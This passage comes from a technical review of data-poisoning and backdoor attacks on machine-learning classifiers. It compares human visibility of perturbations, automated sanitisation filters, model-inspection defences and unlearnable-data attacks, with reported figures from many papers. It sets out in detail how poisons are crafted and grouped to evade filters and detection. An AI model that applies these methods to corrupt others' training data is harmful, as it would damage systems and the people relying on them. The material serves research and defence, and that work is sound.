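People don't judge images by pixel distance, so a better choice of ε would not solve the problem. Sen and colleagues showed participants a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and let them strengthen a change with the arrow keys until it became just noticeable. They enrolled 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

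No pixel norm can reliably predict whether people will notice a change, because where the change falls also matters. Two versions of the cat image each had 288 red values changed by the same amount, so any pixel norm gives both changes the same size. The typical participant noticed the changes at 62 steps of brightness when they were scattered at random, but at 37 steps when they were around the cat's eyes.

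Changing more of a picture can make the change less noticeable. In the panda picture, participants typically noticed a square of altered pixels in the middle at 6 steps, but noticed an alteration of the whole picture only at 9.5. The square presumably stood out because of its edges. Of the measures Sen and colleagues tested, an ℓ3 norm came closest to people's judgements, but it still varied considerably. Their participants had also seen the original picture, which someone checking scraped data usually hasn't.

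People agree to some extent about how similar images look. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 observers judged how similar various images were to an original. Their choices differed by less than one on average from each other's, but by more than one from the ranking given by the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of all the changes.

Pixel distance can be large even when people barely see a change, most plainly when the change is geometric. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slightly shifted or rotated picture looks almost the same to people but can be far from the original in pixel distance, because every edge moves. As an alternative to pixel distance, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, against people's judgements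 of seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. LPIPS worked best with features from AlexNet, an early image classifier.

### A test with poisoned images

*WaNet* (2021) uses a slight warp of the whole picture as a backdoor trigger, and a model trained on the warped pictures learns to respond to the warp. The experimenters took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made a poisoned copy of each, and asked 40 people which of the 50 images were genuine. They repeated the test for four older triggers, including a pasted patch and a faint overlaid pattern, and told the participants beforehand how each attack worked.

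| Trigger | Poisoned images mistaken for genuine | Genuine images mistaken for poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Blended image | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Striped pattern (SIG) | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Reflection (ReFool) | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% |

Warping was far harder to spot than the older triggers. But the paper's conclusion that its images are "undetectable by humans" goes too far, since participants caught 61.4% of them. The signs they caught most often included a circular one that was not quite round and another with a slightly curved edge. Participants also judged only the pictures, although this attack changes the labels too.

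*How Real Is Real?* (2024) describes a more careful test. Participants first pass a colour-vision check, because colour-blind people would make most attacks seem less visible than they are. They must then identify the altered image in at least five pairs to show they understand the task. The main part includes six images to check that participants are still paying attention. The researchers determine by experiment how many participants they need for each combination of attack and model.

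The evidence for GAN-made poisons falls well short of this. The papers on pGAN, DeepPoison and latent interpolation offer only example pictures or the experimenters' own inspection. Readers can judge the example pictures for themselves, but they see only those the researchers selected, and nobody records how often they can pick out the fakes.

### Blurred images that people still recognise

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) makes a large pixel change that leaves the content recognisable. It blurs every training image, with a different blur for each class, so all dog images get the same blur. A small grid of random weights for each class determines how much of each neighbouring pixel to mix into a given pixel. The method needs no generator or surrogate classifier and processed CIFAR-10 in 10.8 seconds.

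A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images blurred differently for each class reached 18.48% accuracy, compared with 94.66% after clean training. When Sadasivan and colleagues applied the same blur to every class, accuracy was still 90.47%. The blur had therefore left plenty of useful image content, and the damage came from its connection with the label. The poisoned model classified 99.91% of test images correctly when each class had its matching blur, but only 2.53% when each class had another class's blur.

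These changes are very large when measured by pixel distance. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured the average change to a CIFAR-10 image under several attacks (*Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, 2024).

| Attack | Average ℓ2 distance | Average ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 6.63 | 0.54 |
| Noise from *Unlearnable Examples* | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.99 | 0.09 |
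| One-Pixel Shortcut | 1.07 | 0.68 |

One-Pixel Shortcut has the largest ℓ∞ distance, even though it changes only one pixel in each image. CUDA has by far the largest ℓ2 distance, but people can still recognize what its images show.

An image can be recognisable and still have poor quality. Kim and Sandoval-Segura describe the blur as visible, and Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) describe a "severe trade-off between image quality and its poisoning effect" in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*. Sadasivan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since stronger blur lowered the victim's accuracy further. To show that the blur preserves meaning, they cite a network's 90.47% accuracy, which doesn't measure whether a photographer would accept the pictures.

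CUDA's more visible change didn't make it the stronger attack under ordinary training, since the much fainter noise from *Unlearnable Examples* lowered accuracy to 13.20% in the same comparison. CUDA was stronger when the victim used adversarial training, which adds small harmful changes to the images during training so that the model learns to ignore them. Accuracy then recovered to 88.62% with the fainter noise but only to 44.40% with CUDA.

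Even this advantage depends on the victim not knowing which change to undo. Kim and Sandoval-Segura sharpened the blurred images by random amounts and removed the finest detail, which raised accuracy from 23.25% in their version of the experiment to 78.53%. Neither step alone raised accuracy much.

### Whether anyone looks

A poison's visibility matters to an attacker only if someone looks at the data. There is little evidence on how often developers do. Lu and colleagues say that training without any cleaning of the data is "not uncommon in practice", but give no figures. At one image per second, a person would need about 14 hours to view the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and more than three years without a break to view 100 million.

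A spot check takes much less work and would expose the crudest poisons. If 1,500 of 51,500 images are poisoned, a random selection of 100 contains at least one poisoned image about 95% of the time, but at a poison fraction of 0.1% this falls to about 10%. One is probably enough to prompt a closer look if it resembles the meaningless noise that Lu and colleagues obtained without restraints.

Spot checks work poorly against subtle changes because people also suspect genuine images. If the 1,500 poisoned samples were as hard to spot as WaNet's warped signs, a checker who made mistakes at the same rates as the participants in that test would flag about two poisoned images and 17 genuine ones in every 100 images. An attacker's changes can therefore be visible, as long as they look no stranger than the blurred, badly cropped and poorly lit pictures already in the collection.

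A publisher who poisons pictures to protect them has to limit visible damage even if no developer inspects them. Huang and colleagues, for example, wanted protected selfies to stay good enough for social profiles.

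## Why visibility to people and detection by software differ

A person checking a training set looks at each picture and decides whether it seems odd for its label. A program computes a score for each sample, such as its distance from similar samples, and rejects those with the highest scores. It can therefore accept a picture that looks wrong to a person, or reject one that looks fine. In the tests of pGAN, an outlier filter passed most images labelled 5, although some of them looked more like 3s.

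In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked a spam filter whose training data record only how often each word occurs in an email. Their poisoning samples passed automatic filters, but a person might still find them odd, because the word counts need not match any grammatical sentence.

| | Software detects it | Software misses it |
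|---|---|---|
| People notice it | Meaningless noise with pixel values 100 times the normal size, which a check on the range of values would reject | Word counts that fit no grammatical email but pass the filters that Koh and colleagues tested |
| People miss it | An ambiguous but correctly labelled digit, copied hundreds of times, which a search for duplicates would find | A generated photograph that resembles naturally hard examples of its class, as *CLPA* reports |

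In the invented example of the copied digit, each copy looks fine on its own, and any harm comes from the number of copies. The *CLPA* photographs got past one defence, but another might catch them. A sample's place in the table therefore depends on which check the defender runs.

### What the checks measure

Koh and colleagues tested five filters, each of which removed the 5% of samples with the highest scores in each class. The nearest-neighbour filter scores a sample by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, so isolated samples score high. Two others measure a sample's distance from its class average. One uses straight-line distance, and the other, the slab filter, counts only distance along the line that joins the two class averages. The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the samples that the model fits worst.

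The fifth filter uses reconstruction error. Genuine data often vary in only a few main ways, so a program can describe most samples well with a short list of numbers. The filter finds the main directions of variation, rebuilds each sample from those directions alone and measures what is missing:

reconstruction error = ‖x − BBᵀx‖₂,

where the columns of B are the main directions. Suppose genuine samples have two values that are always nearly equal, so the main direction is the diagonal. The sample (3, 1) becomes (2, 2) when rebuilt, an error of about 1.41. The sample (10, 10) has no error at all, even if every genuine value is below 4. A filter based on distance from the class average would catch that one easily. For images, defenders often use a neural network to compress and rebuild each picture, and DeepPoison reportedly kept a high success rate after such a check.

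Clustering works on the features a trained network extracts from the images. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) note in *Pick your Poison* that images with a backdoor trigger form a dense cluster in these features, even when the pictures have little in common. Spectral methods look for a direction in which the features or gradients vary unusually strongly, then score each sample by how far it lies along that direction. A few hundred samples that all push the model the same way can create such a direction.

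A defender can also inspect the finished model instead of the training data. The Neural Cleanse method searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to one class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model may contain a backdoor. However, some patterns of this kind also work on clean models. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse produced a pattern that resembled a plane and made the model classify images as airplanes, although no attacker had planted it.

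Lukas and Kerschbaum tried to reduce these false leads. They retrained a copy of the suspect model on a small set of trusted images to remove any backdoor, then searched for a pattern that caused errors in the original but not in the copy. Clean and backdoored models share many accidental weaknesses, so a pattern that works only on the original is more likely to be a planted trigger. This method can detect a backdoor even if none of the poisoned images look altered.

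### The attack strength vs. detectability dilemma

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied a poisoning attack on LASSO. This is a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero and so selects which columns of a table a classifier will use. The attacker moves a poisoning sample x_c to maximise

W = average loss + λΩ(w),

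where w stands for the weights that LASSO learns from data that include x_c, and λΩ(w) is its usual penalty on large weights. Nothing in W keeps x_c close to genuine data. In the experimenters' replication, the sample moved outward until it reached the edge of the permitted region, which the attacker had drawn arbitrarily. Unlike a pixel value, a word count or an income has no upper limit. A wide region makes the attack strong and the sample easy to detect, while a narrow one hides the sample and weakens the attack.

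Frederickson and colleagues added a penalty for being an outlier:

W′ = W − φΛ(x_c).

Here Λ measures how easily an outlier detector would pick out the sample, and φ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. They proposed two forms of Λ. The first is a power of the distance to the k-th nearest genuine sample, which rises gradually. The direction of this penalty changes abruptly when a different sample becomes the k-th nearest, and the search often got stuck, so they left this form out of the experiments. The second form, which they used, is zero while the nearest genuine sample is within a chosen distance, d, and infinite beyond it. Because this penalty is always either zero or infinite, φ has no effect and d alone controls the attack.

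They tested the attack on three tables:

- Spambase describes emails by 57 numbers, mostly word and character frequencies.
- The credit approval data describe applicants to a Japanese credit company by 15 features.
- The congressional voting data record how 435 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 16 matters in 1984.

They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each table, they mixed two attack samples with 40 genuine ones and applied four outlier detectors. Three detectors gave the original attack's samples the highest scores on all three tables: one that measured the distance to the nearest genuine sample, one that drew a boundary around the genuine data, and an isolation forest, which scored samples by how few random splits separated them from the rest. The fourth compared the density around a sample with the density around its neighbours.

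When d, the distance allowed to the attacker, was 1, the attack samples rarely had the highest outlier score, and most scored well below many genuine samples. The scores generally rose when the experimenters raised d from 0 to 10. They describe this as a clear trade-off between strength and detectability for every table and detector, but they didn't report any loss of accuracy on the three tables. Their plots show outlier scores against d, and samples further from genuine data get higher scores, as expected.

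In the voting data, a distance check can also miss invalid votes. A yes-or-no column has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 before rescaling, so the two answers are at least 2 units apart afterwards. A record within 1 unit of a genuine one must therefore either copy all its votes exactly or contain a value that is neither yes nor no. A simple check for permitted values would reject any such value, however close the record was to real data.

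The accuracy figures come from an artificial two-column data set with 50 genuine samples and one attack sample. When the defender had no detector, average accuracy over 50 runs fell from 96.1% to 87.8%. A detector that rejected any sample more than a set distance from its nearest neighbour limited the damage.

| Defender's distance threshold | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No detector | 87.8% |
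| 5 | 93.9% |
| 3 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 94.1% |

The detector removed any sample past the threshold, but an attacker who stayed just inside it still reduced accuracy by about two points. Relaxing the threshold from 1 to 5 barely changed the damage. Most of the extra damage required samples more than 5 units away, which even the most lenient detector would catch.

### How grouped samples pass filters

Frederickson and colleagues tested at most two attack samples at a time, and a lone sample far from the data is easy to detect. Koh and colleagues placed many samples close together, so each had many near neighbours. A filter that measures distances within the whole unverified training set can miss such a group, even when it is far from the genuine data.

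Grouping also helps poisoned samples pass filters based on reconstruction error or loss. A large enough group can become one of the main directions of variation in the data, so a reconstruction filter rebuilds its members accurately. A loss filter's model is also more likely to fit a group than a single sample, because fitting one member fits the others too.

Koh and colleagues proved that grouping poisoning samples together need not weaken an attack on logistic regression or a two-class support vector machine. The proof applies when the filters accept a fixed, convex region for each class. If some set of poisoning samples in those regions can make training produce particular parameters, then copies of two distinct samples, one per class, can do the same without increasing the total number of samples. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could add a little random noise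 to each copy.

Grouping doesn't help against the two filters that use class averages, because a small number of samples barely moves an average. For these filters, the attackers constrained the optimisation to keep every sample within the accepted region. Two of their three attacks also began by choosing "decoy" parameters, which classify test data badly but fit the training data fairly well. The attackers then looked for samples that would lead training towards those parameters, much as gradient cancelling does. They could also require the samples to have a low loss under the decoy parameters, so that a filter that removes badly fitting samples would miss them.

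At 3% poison, which is about 124 samples for the Enron email collection, the attacks raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The higher error rates were measured against whichever filter worked best. Earlier attacks designed without regard to filters were ineffective against the same defences.

Images were harder to poison. The error on features from photographs of dogs and fish rose from about 1% to 8%, and the error on handwritten 1s and 7s barely changed. Earlier work had proved that the two filters based on class averages protect the digits well when only a small fraction of the data is poisoned. The digits are also easy to separate and have far fewer columns than samples. The other three data sets have more columns than samples, which may make them easier to attack.

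The conditions favored the attackers, who knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure, and who attacked only linear models. The results still show that a sample can be statistically ordinary and harmful. On Enron, one version of the constrained attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error, while an attack based on gradients through the trained model took 286 minutes, even with a graphics card.

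### Damage and detection risk in regression

Regression models predict a number, so an attacker can alter a label by a small amount instead of switching it to another class. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, treat damage and the risk of detection as competing objectives:

max over P in Φ of α L(T, ŵ) − (1 − α) R.

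L(T, ŵ) is again the poisoned model's loss on clean examples, and R is the risk of detection. Unlike pGAN's realism weight, this α favours stealth when it is lower. At α = 1 the attacker considers only damage.

To define R, they fit a regression to clean data and calculate σ, the typical distance of genuine samples from its line. They then multiply the poisoning samples' losses measured from two parallel lines, one σ above and one σ below. For one sample at distance r from the original line, leaving out any penalty on the model's weights, this gives

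R = (r² − σ²)² / 4.

R is zero at r = σ, σ⁴/4 on the line itself and 16σ⁴ at r = 3σ. A poisoning sample therefore has the lowest R at about the distance where many genuine samples also lie. A sample there can still pull the line in the wrong direction, and a large group of them can pull it far.

The two terms in the objective can differ greatly in size. In a synthetic example, lowering α from 1 to 0.6 made the poisoning samples jump from far outliers to ordinary positions, because R dominated the objective. After the experimenters rescaled both terms, the samples moved more gradually. As with pGAN, a weight of 0.5 doesn't by itself balance the two aims.

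They attacked linear regression models on four data sets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. They also attacked neural networks on the loan and heart data. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Three standard defences faced attacks at several values of α:

- TRIM repeatedly selects the part of the data with the lowest loss and trains on it.
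- Huber regression gives large errors less influence than ordinary regression does.
- SEVER computes the gradient for each sample and uses a spectral method to find outliers.

Without a defence, attacks with a higher α did more damage. All three defences did poorly against stealthy attacks, and at α = 0.1 most made the model worse than no defence. Huber regression performed poorly on every data set except appliances, whatever the value of α. Even against attacks designed only for damage, some defences helped at low poison fractions (below about 15%, for example) but did harm at higher ones.

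A defence can do harm by deleting the wrong samples. TRIM relies on poisoning samples fitting the model worse than genuine ones. Once there are enough poisoning samples, the model shifts towards them and the genuine samples have the larger errors. In a synthetic test, TRIM began to miss poisoning samples at a poison fraction of about 24%, even though the experimenters had supplied the number of poisoning samples, which a real defender wouldn't know.

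Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which fits a regression that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It rejects samples outside an interval around the predicted value. Poisoning samples that are inconsistent with the genuine data increase the estimated uncertainty and widen the interval, which presumably keeps some genuine samples from being rejected. The defender doesn't have to guess what fraction of the data is poisoned or provide trusted data.

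BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20–30% of the data were poison, including when the attacker aimed for stealth. At lower fractions it was about as good as the others. DUTI, a defence that uses a small trusted set, also did well except on house prices. The attacker didn't design the samples to evade BayesClean, so these tests are weak evidence of how it would cope with an attacker who knew about it.

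Such high poison fractions would be unusual for photographs scraped from the web. The researchers argue that they are realistic for industrial sensors, where many devices come from one supplier and share the same vulnerability. An attacker who controls a third of the sensors can do a lot of damage by altering each reading only slightly, so making each sample less suspicious doesn't necessarily weaken the overall attack.

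### How the number of samples affects detection

Adding poisoned samples can also expose an attack. Lukas and Kerschbaum varied the number of images with a backdoor trigger and tested whether their model inspection could tell backdoored models from clean ones. Their detection score applies to whole models rather than individual samples. It is the probability that a backdoored model looks more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

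| Data | Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial pattern | 500 | 98% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Warping | 500 | 29% | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | Patch | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | Patch | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial pattern | 500, each repeated 50 times | 46% | 0.55 |
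| ImageNet | Reflection | 500, each repeated 50 times | 74% | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | Warping | 500, each repeated 50 times | 20% | 0.63 |

Every patch-poisoned image on CIFAR-10 carried the same small picture of an apple, which was equally visible whether the attacker planted 5 images or 20. With 5 images in a training set of 50,000, the inspection did little better than guessing, although the attack worked most of the time. With 20, the backdoor worked nearly every time and was much easier to detect. Detection didn't get much easier after the success rate levelled off, presumably because extra poisoned images then changed the model less.

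The type of trigger also affected detection. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial pattern (one computed to mislead a classifier) worked almost as often as 20 patches did, but the backdoored model was harder to detect. The inspection compares a suspect model with a repaired copy, and the copy may also respond to an adversarial pattern. People had the most trouble spotting warping in the WaNet test, and warping also had low detection scores here. But it seldom worked in these models, so there was less of a backdoor to find.

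Repeating images 50 times made the clean-label attacks strong enough to study on ImageNet. A search for duplicates would easily catch a real attacker who planted 50 exact copies of each image, but the experiment did not include such a search. The ImageNet scores are rough because each setting used only a few models.

A backdoor planted with few samples is also easier to remove. Lukas and Kerschbaum removed backdoors by retraining poisoned models on trusted data equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. This lowered accuracy by about one point for a model poisoned with 10 images and by nearly two points for one poisoned with 2,000. Planting more samples makes the backdoor harder to remove, but also gives the defender more reason to suspect that there is one.

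They also designed an attack to survive such repairs. It divides a large trigger into eight pieces, puts one piece in each training image it alters, and later uses several pieces together. The backdoor still worked after repair, but the model was easy to identify as backdoored. Among the attacks that altered only training data, they found none that was both hard to detect and hard to remove.

### Federated learning

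In federated learning, the server receives only model updates and averages them, so the organiser can't look at any images. If one participant in ten moves a parameter by 1 and the others don't change it, the average moves by only 0.1. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this averaging can make mislabelled data largely ineffective. The attacker can compensate by sending a larger update, but that makes it easier to spot.

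The defender therefore checks updates instead of images. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours, much as a nearest-neighbour filter does with images. Other methods group updates into clusters or look for unusual directions of variation. *GShield* (2025) learns what harmless updates normally look like and flags those that differ, without needing clean data on the server. The federated learning review reports that some filters cut attack success to nearly zero while leaving clean accuracy unchanged or slightly higher.

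GAN-generated data can expose an attacker by being too uniform. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PCDM* that VagueGAN, which generates vague images for poisoning, leads to local models that are unusually consistent with each other. A server that checks only for outliers could miss this, but one that tracks the spread of the updates over time could detect it. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) similarly suggests flagging "suspiciously consistent gradient distortions".

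Koh and colleagues got poisoning samples past a nearest-neighbour filter by placing them close together, but a check for too little variation may detect such samples for the same reason. Sun and colleagues propose using a diffusion model instead of a GAN because the random steps in its generation process produce more varied samples. A setting called the poisoning vector controls how much those samples differ from genuine data.

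Researchers compared seven attacks against eleven defences on five data sets. They report that their diffusion attack lowered the shared model's accuracy more than the other attacks while causing fewer statistical anomalies. They also state that more effective poisoned models generally differ more from harmless ones, so the trade-off between strength and stealth also appears in the model updates. If their attack is better on both counts, the older GAN attacks were weaker than they could have been at a given level of stealth, but the trade-off remains.

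*PoiCGAN* is designed to make its updates less conspicuous by causing only one type of error, in which the model classifies images of a source class as a target class. The attacker trains a conditional GAN and also shows its discriminator images with mismatched labels. The generator therefore learns to produce source-class images when given the target label, so each generated image already has the wrong label. The attacker limits the number of training rounds to keep the resulting local model from looking abnormal.

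The attack was designed for industrial images, such as photographs of surface defects. *PoiCGAN* reports an average attack success rate 83.97% higher than the baseline attacks, with the main task's accuracy falling by less than 8.87%. A fall close to 8.87% would be obvious if the server tested each new model on its own data. Nobody sees the training images in this setting, though a person who did might also notice the mismatched labels.

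### Recommendation records and network traffic

A recommender system learns from records of what people clicked, bought or rated. Zhao and colleagues mention GAN attacks on the interaction records used to recommend cloud programming interfaces. A single record, such as a user's choice of three services, has no visual appearance. The closest equivalent to visibility is whether a user's whole history is plausible, including the number of items, their popularity and which ones occur together. A generator could learn those patterns from real histories, and a discriminator could reward it for matching them.

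Network traffic has stricter rules, because a changed record must still describe traffic that could exist. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses a GAN that divides each record into features that an attacker can change and features that must stay fixed. For example, an attacker might be able to vary the pauses between packets but not the protocol that an attack needs. The generator produces only the changeable features, and the program combines them with the original fixed ones before the discriminator compares the result with harmless traffic. This GAN creates inputs that evade a trained detector rather than poisoning training data, but a poisoner would face the same restriction.

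Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data without a GAN in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. They altered as little as 0.001% of the data, or one record in 100,000, to plant backdoors in models that classify summaries of network connections. The attacks had high success rates, and the models' performance on clean inputs stayed close to normal. At that rate of poisoning, someone who read 1,000 random records would have only about a 1% chance of finding an altered one.

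Their defence examines the model instead. It makes small, constrained changes to inputs to find features that might act as a trigger, and compares the model with a distilled baseline, a second model trained to imitate the first. Differences in their behaviour can reveal a backdoor that the baseline did not learn. The defender can then remove the suspect records or prune the neurons that respond to the trigger.

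## How the effect changes with the perturbation budget

Experiments that alter real images can vary ε while keeping everything else the same, so they show most directly how much extra harm a larger change does. The main results come from two 2021 studies by Fowl and colleagues, which altered every training image to make a released dataset useless to anyone who scraped it. Both studies optimised the changes to each image directly instead of using a GAN, so the results don't depend on how well a generator has learned its task.

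### Gradient alignment at several budgets

The earlier study used gradient alignment, a method adapted from Witches' Brew. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, first trained a network on clean images. They then worked out which direction its parameters would have to move to make it worse at classifying those images. Finally, they altered the images so that ordinary training on them would push the parameters in nearly that direction. The program minimised

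A = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖₂ ‖v‖₂),

where v is the gradient of the usual training loss on the altered images. The gradient u comes from the clean images and a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and only 0.11 when p is 0.1, so reducing it makes the network worse. A is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

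The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images. For the faces, accuracy is the share of photographs in which the network identified the right person.

| Data | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.70% | not tested | 37.58% | 27.49% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.16% | 68.15% | 55.34% | 43.14% | not tested |
| CelebA faces | 91.02% | not tested | 85.54% | 61.53% | 39.77% |

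Larger changes did more harm on all three data sets. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the smallest changes did the most harm for their size. The first 8/255 lowered an ImageNet model's accuracy by 28 points, and the next 8/255 lowered it by another 10. On CIFAR-10, the first 4/255 did about as much harm as the next 12/255.

In face recognition, by contrast, a limit of 8/255 lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points, and doubling the limit lowered it by another 24. Face recognition is harder to poison because the trained network only extracts features, which a separate step compares with reference photographs of people who weren't in the training set. The attacker therefore has to spoil the features in general, and can't alter the reference photographs. Crafting the changes with a better surrogate, the larger ResNet-50, partly made up for the small budget and lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 79.53%.

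Fowl and colleagues also tried to make the changes less visible by adding a penalty to the attacker's objective while keeping ε at 8/255. Without a penalty, the CIFAR-10 model reached 44.82% accuracy. A penalty based on structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, raised this to 51.09%. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels gave 53.39%, and penalising the ℓ2 norm gave 69.8%. Each penalty made the changes less visible in their judgement, but weakened the attack. Because nobody measured visibility, the figures don't show which penalty best balances visibility against attack strength.

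### Attacking a trained network

In the later study, Fowl and colleagues replaced gradient alignment with a simpler objective. They trained a network on clean images, fixed its parameters and altered each image to raise that network's loss, without trying to predict the victim's training. These adversarial examples kept their original labels and went into the victim's training set.

ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.56% with clean training data to 40.14% with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 6.25% with 8/255. The other four networks followed the same pattern, although VGG19, an older design, still reached 52.97% at 4/255. Even at 4/255, the attack lowered accuracy more than gradient alignment did at 8/255.

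In a second version, the attacker moved every image of one class towards one chosen wrong class, rather than moving each image away from its own class in any direction. On CIFAR-10, for example, all planes took on features that the fixed network associated with cats, and all cats took on features it associated with frogs.

| Data | Limit | Away from the correct class | Towards a chosen wrong class |
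|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 40.14% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 6.25% | 7.25% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 36.63% | 1.45% |

On ImageNet, the choice of objective mattered far more than the budget. Class-targeted changes of 4/255 left the model with 3.57% accuracy, while untargeted changes of 8/255 left it with 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted changes push images towards a small number of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the added features are poor predictors of an image's label and the victim's network can ignore them. Class-targeted changes push each class towards its own wrong class, so the added features predict the label reliably and the network learns them.

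On CIFAR-10 the two versions performed almost equally at 8/255, perhaps because both had already pushed accuracy below random guessing. The class-targeted version had a clear advantage only at the smaller limit. Comparing two attacks at one value of ε can therefore hide a large difference between them.

### Different attacks at the same budget

Fowl and colleagues also compared several methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a ResNet-18 as the victim.

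| Change to the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog, which tries to make the training gradients vanish | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10% |
| Noise from *Unlearnable Examples* | 19.85% |
| Adversarial examples | 6.25% |

The size of a change has little effect by itself. Random noise that changed each value by the full amount allowed lowered accuracy by only four points. Under the same budget, DeepConfuse, which trains an autoencoder to add noise within a fixed limit, lowered accuracy by 63 points, and adversarial examples lowered it by 88.

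The strength of the attack also depends on how many steps the attacker uses to search for the changes. A one-step search for adversarial examples left the victim with 76.35% accuracy, compared with 16.53% after 50 steps and 6.25% after 250. The choice of surrogate had an even larger effect. Changes made using an adversarially trained surrogate left the victim with 81.79% accuracy. Such a network is insensitive to many faint patterns, so changes designed to mislead it contain fewer of the patterns that an ordinary network would learn.

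The gradient-alignment figure in this comparison, 53.67%, is higher than the 36.83% that the earlier study reported for the same method, data and limit. The training set-up probably accounts for most of the gap. In the test that gave 36.83%, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training procedure. When Fowl and colleagues trained the victim with independent code that the attacker hadn't seen, accuracy was 55.34%, close to 53.67%.

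The later comparison may also combine results from different set-ups. Its figures for random noise and TensorClog exactly match those in the earlier study, but its clean accuracy is 94.56% instead of 93.16%. For DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10, the inventors reported an accuracy of 28.77%, the comparison above gives 31.10%, and van Vlijmen and colleagues measured 13.34%. A gap of 15 points between attacks in different papers may therefore be due more to how the victim was trained than to the attacks.

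### What the victim learns from adversarial examples

Adversarial examples might ruin training simply because they are unlike ordinary photographs, or because they contain useful features of the wrong class. If a picture of a plane is labeled "plane" but contains faint features of a cat, a network could learn to associate those features with planes and then misclassify real cats.

Fowl and colleagues tested this by keeping the altered images but relabelling each one with the class that the attacker's network now assigned to it, so the altered plane was labelled "cat". Nearly all of these labels look wrong to a person, but a ResNet-18 trained on them still classified 78.98% of clean test images correctly, up from 6.25% with the original labels. Training on the attacker's network's full list of class probabilities instead of a single label gave 75.69%.

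The labels came from a network trained on clean data, so a new model might have learned from them regardless of what the images contained. To check this, the researchers used the same network to assign CIFAR-10 classes to photographs of house numbers. A ResNet-18 trained on those photographs reached only 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the useful information must have been in the altered images.

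In another test, every picture of a cat was removed from the relabelled data. The trained network could still recognise ordinary cats because it had learned about them from altered pictures of another class.

The victim's network classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.16% of their unaltered versions. A developer who watched only the training accuracy would see nothing wrong. Relabelling isn't a practical remedy, because it requires a network trained on the clean images.

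### Small changes in targeted attacks

A targeted attack has to change the model's answer for only one or a few inputs, so each poisoning sample may not have to affect the model as much. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping et al., 2020) tested this kind of attack on CIFAR-10. The attack trains a surrogate model for two steps on data that include the poisoning samples, measures how close the surrogate is to misclassifying the target, and adjusts the samples to bring it closer. It averages the result over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, because samples crafted against one surrogate failed against newly trained models.

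The attack has two budgets. The first is the usual ε, normally 8/255. The second limits recolouring, which shifts all pixels of the same colour in the same way. At the normal settings, with 1% of the training set poisoned, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across several networks and two pairs of classes.

Huang and colleagues varied both budgets while trying to make a model classify one photograph of a bird as a dog, again with a poison fraction of 1%. Larger limits gave higher success rates, and they judged that an attacker could exceed the normal limits without obviously changing the images' appearance. An ε of 2/255 with half the usual recolouring still had "notable" success. They showed the success rates only in a bar chart. Success varied widely between target photographs in the same study, so this bird may not be typical.

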